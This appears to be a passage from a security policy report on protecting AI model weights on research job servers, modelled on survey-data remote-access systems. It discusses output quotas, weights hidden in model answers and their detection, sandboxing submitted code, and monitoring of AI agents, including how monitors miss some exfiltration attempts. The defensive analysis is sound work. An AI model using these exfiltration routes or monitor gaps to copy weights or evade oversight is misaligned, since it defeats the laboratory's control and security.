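With survey data, a limit on output cannot prevent disclosure. JoSuA's limit of 8 megabytes per job leaves room for about 600 of the records that SAS copied into ANDRE's log, and disclosing even one would be a breach. The same 8 megabytes would hold only 0.0004% of the hypothetical checkpoint. A user who sent 170 jobs a year, about the average on LISSY, and filled each job's output with weights would need roughly 1,470 years to copy all of it.

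The limit also works when the server fails to detect weights in a job's output, because disguised weights still take up space. An attacker might accept a less precise copy that stores each weight in half a byte, which reduces the total to 500 gigabytes, or 500,000 jobs that each return a megabyte.

Limiting the output of each job does not stop users from copying the weights if they can submit enough jobs. If 30,000 submitters each received 8 megabytes a day and pooled the results, they could assemble the 2-terabyte checkpoint in less than nine days. The server therefore also needs a limit on the total output sent to all users. If that limit were 1 gigabyte a day, copying the checkpoint would take about five and a half years, even if the whole allowance were used for copying, and the laboratory might have replaced the model several times by then.

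Anthropic already uses the size of its weights in this way, though on its internal network rather than a research server. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on the rate at which data can leave the company's systems. An unusual flow of data can reveal an attempted theft, which security systems can then block. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to become so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would have great difficulty taking the weights before someone noticed. Anthropic also says that introducing the limits forced it to find out how data moved around the company.

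A model's ordinary answers can also carry hidden data out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether answers are consistent with what the model should have produced. It estimates that this would increase the time needed to steal the weights from two days to more than a year. The check detects hidden messages but does not block them, so the laboratory still has to respond when one is detected.

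Later work made the check practical to run continuously. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a laboratory can apply after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. A busy server produces so many answers that even a small chance of error on each one would soon lead to constant alarms. The test still missed some transmissions that might be too slow for stealing the weights in bulk but were fast enough for a small secret.

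### When a small output is valuable

Limiting output to a few megabytes does not protect a server password or the key that decrypts the checkpoint, because either would fit in any output. The server should therefore not keep them where a submitted program can read them.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can convey a laboratory's methods for training a better model. Even without seeing the training code, an outside researcher could learn details of the design from error messages, layer names or a job's memory use. A weight server would therefore have to clean its logs, as ANDRE did.

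If the training data contained private documents, a model may be able to repeat some of them. Extracting one medical letter this way would be a disclosure in the original sense, and the statistical offices' concern about single records would apply again. An evaluation score can also be sensitive, for example if it shows that an unreleased model is good at finding security flaws. The laboratory might want to approve such scores before researchers publish them, however small the output.

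Developers can also make valuable changes to a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights alone. Suppose the trillion-parameter model has 200 layers, and the adapter changes one grid of 20,000 by 20,000 weights in each. Adapters commonly store such a change as the product of two narrow grids. If each narrow grid is 20,000 by 8, the adapter needs 320,000 numbers per layer instead of 400 million, and 128 megabytes for all 200 layers. At JoSuA's limit, someone could take the whole adapter in 16 jobs. If the original model is open, the adapter is the only part worth stealing, and a limit designed to protect 2 terabytes of weights would not protect it.

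### Training jobs and raw values

Blocking every operation that saves weights would make training impossible. A long training run must write checkpoints to resume after a fault, and researchers who study how a model develops need the intermediate versions. A run that saves 100 checkpoints of 2 terabytes each writes 200 terabytes, even though the researcher may want only a graph of how the error rate fell.

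The server could distinguish saving from exporting. A training program would send the server a request to save a checkpoint, and the server would put it in protected storage and return a name. Later jobs could load the checkpoint by that name, which would work like an alias on LISSY. SOEPremote's `soepkeep` is a precedent for replacing a command this way. Every checkpoint made from a confidential model would have to fall under the same rules as the original, because a few steps of training hardly change a model.

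Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is a harder case because its methods often start from raw activations, which can take up more space than the weights. If each of the 200 layers passes on 20,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), the activations for one token take up 8 megabytes, JoSuA's limit for an entire job. A text of 250,000 tokens, about the length of two novels, produces 2 terabytes of activations, as much as the checkpoint.

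Researchers can avoid exporting most of this by running the analysis on the server. In activation patching, for example, they replace activations from one text with activations from another to see which part of the model is responsible for an answer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had NDIF calculate the effect on the answer and return only that. They found this much faster than using Petals, which sends activations to the researcher's computer and back. They did it to save time, but it would also keep the activations inside the laboratory.

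Sometimes a researcher needs the raw weights, for instance to work out which words a neuron makes more likely. In the invented model, the weights leading out of one neuron are 20,000 numbers, or 40 kilobytes, which is one fifty-millionth of the checkpoint. A laboratory could release them, and could even grant a few hundred such requests, as long as it kept track of the total released.

For model weights, the Australian job server, with its quota of 30 records, is a better example to follow than ANDRE. The Australian bureau had to edit the records first, but a small quota of raw weights carries much less risk, so the laboratory does not need to alter them. Banning every listing command would hinder researchers considerably and add little protection beyond a strict limit on the total number of weights listed.

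### Code that can do anything

LISSY's deny list is a particularly poor fit for PyTorch because PyTorch programs are written in Python, which can open files, start other programs and connect to the internet. Thousands of add-on packages provide further ways to do each. A filter that searches for the usual command for saving a tensor would catch careless users but delay almost no one who was trying to get around it. Governments may also try to steal weights, and they have far more skill and money than anyone who might snoop on a household survey.

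A laboratory could respond by accepting only intervention graphs or calls to its own functions. Any allow list makes researchers wait for new methods to be added, and this could be an especially serious drawback in a young field where much of the work is inventing them.

The server could instead accept any Python program and restrict the environment it runs in. The program would run on a computer with no internet connection, no access to other users' files, and only one output channel. The server would have to measure everything sent through that channel, including error messages and images. A flaw in the isolation might let a program bypass the limit on output altogether. Accepting a graph exposes less of the server to attack than accepting arbitrary code, but more than accepting no code at all.

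The choice may depend on the user. SOEPremote could set its checks separately for each person. A laboratory might similarly start new users on graphs and allow general code only to groups it knows. The same limit on total output would apply in both cases.

### Programs submitted by AI agents

The survey systems are designed for a person who writes each program and waits for the result. In AI laboratories, software now does much of this work. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering tasks at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly one per agent every 80 seconds.

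Staff could not review all of these. At only ten seconds each, a billion would take 2.8 million hours, a month's work for about 17,000 people. It would be more manageable to send staff only the suspicious ones, as LISSY does with jobs. Anthropic passes every action through an automatic monitor before the agent carries it out, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. At ten minutes each, 22 people could review those in a month.

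Anthropic sends even fewer cases to people. A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. Staff receive about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000. The figures cover all kinds of misbehaviour, not just attempts to copy weights, and they do not show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

A missed action matters less with weights than with survey records if the output limit holds. Suppose 1,000 of the billion actions were attempts to export 8 megabytes of weights, and the monitor missed 1% of them. Ten would succeed and remove 80 megabytes, or 0.004% of the checkpoint. But an error that lets one attempt through may let identical attempts through too, and 30,000 agents could make them quickly. The limit on total output has to be independent of the monitor so that one error does not defeat both.

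Agents also weaken the controls on people. An agent cannot sign a contract, and suspending one achieves little if its user can start another. The laboratory can hold the person who started the agent responsible if the log links every job to that person. It should also give each person one output allowance to share among all their agents. Otherwise a researcher who started 100 agents would have 100 times the allowance of a colleague who worked alone, even if nobody intended harm.

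A list of permitted operations suits agents better than written rules of conduct. NVIDIA's NemoClaw confines agents to a restricted environment and by default blocks actions involving networks, files, running programs and requests to AI models. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, operators can loosen each of these restrictions, at some risk. The default settings let an agent ask the attached AI service only for a text response or a list of available models. A weight server could likewise let agents run evaluations and calculate activation statistics, but not request raw weights.

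Somebody still has to decide when to make an exception, for example when an agent needs more output than its allowance. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its security measures for weights include two-party authorisation, so that nobody can take certain steps alone. This would protect much less if both parties were agents running the same model, since a misleading request that convinced one would probably convince the other. At least one should be a person, and the laboratory would have to keep exceptions rare enough for that person to read each request.
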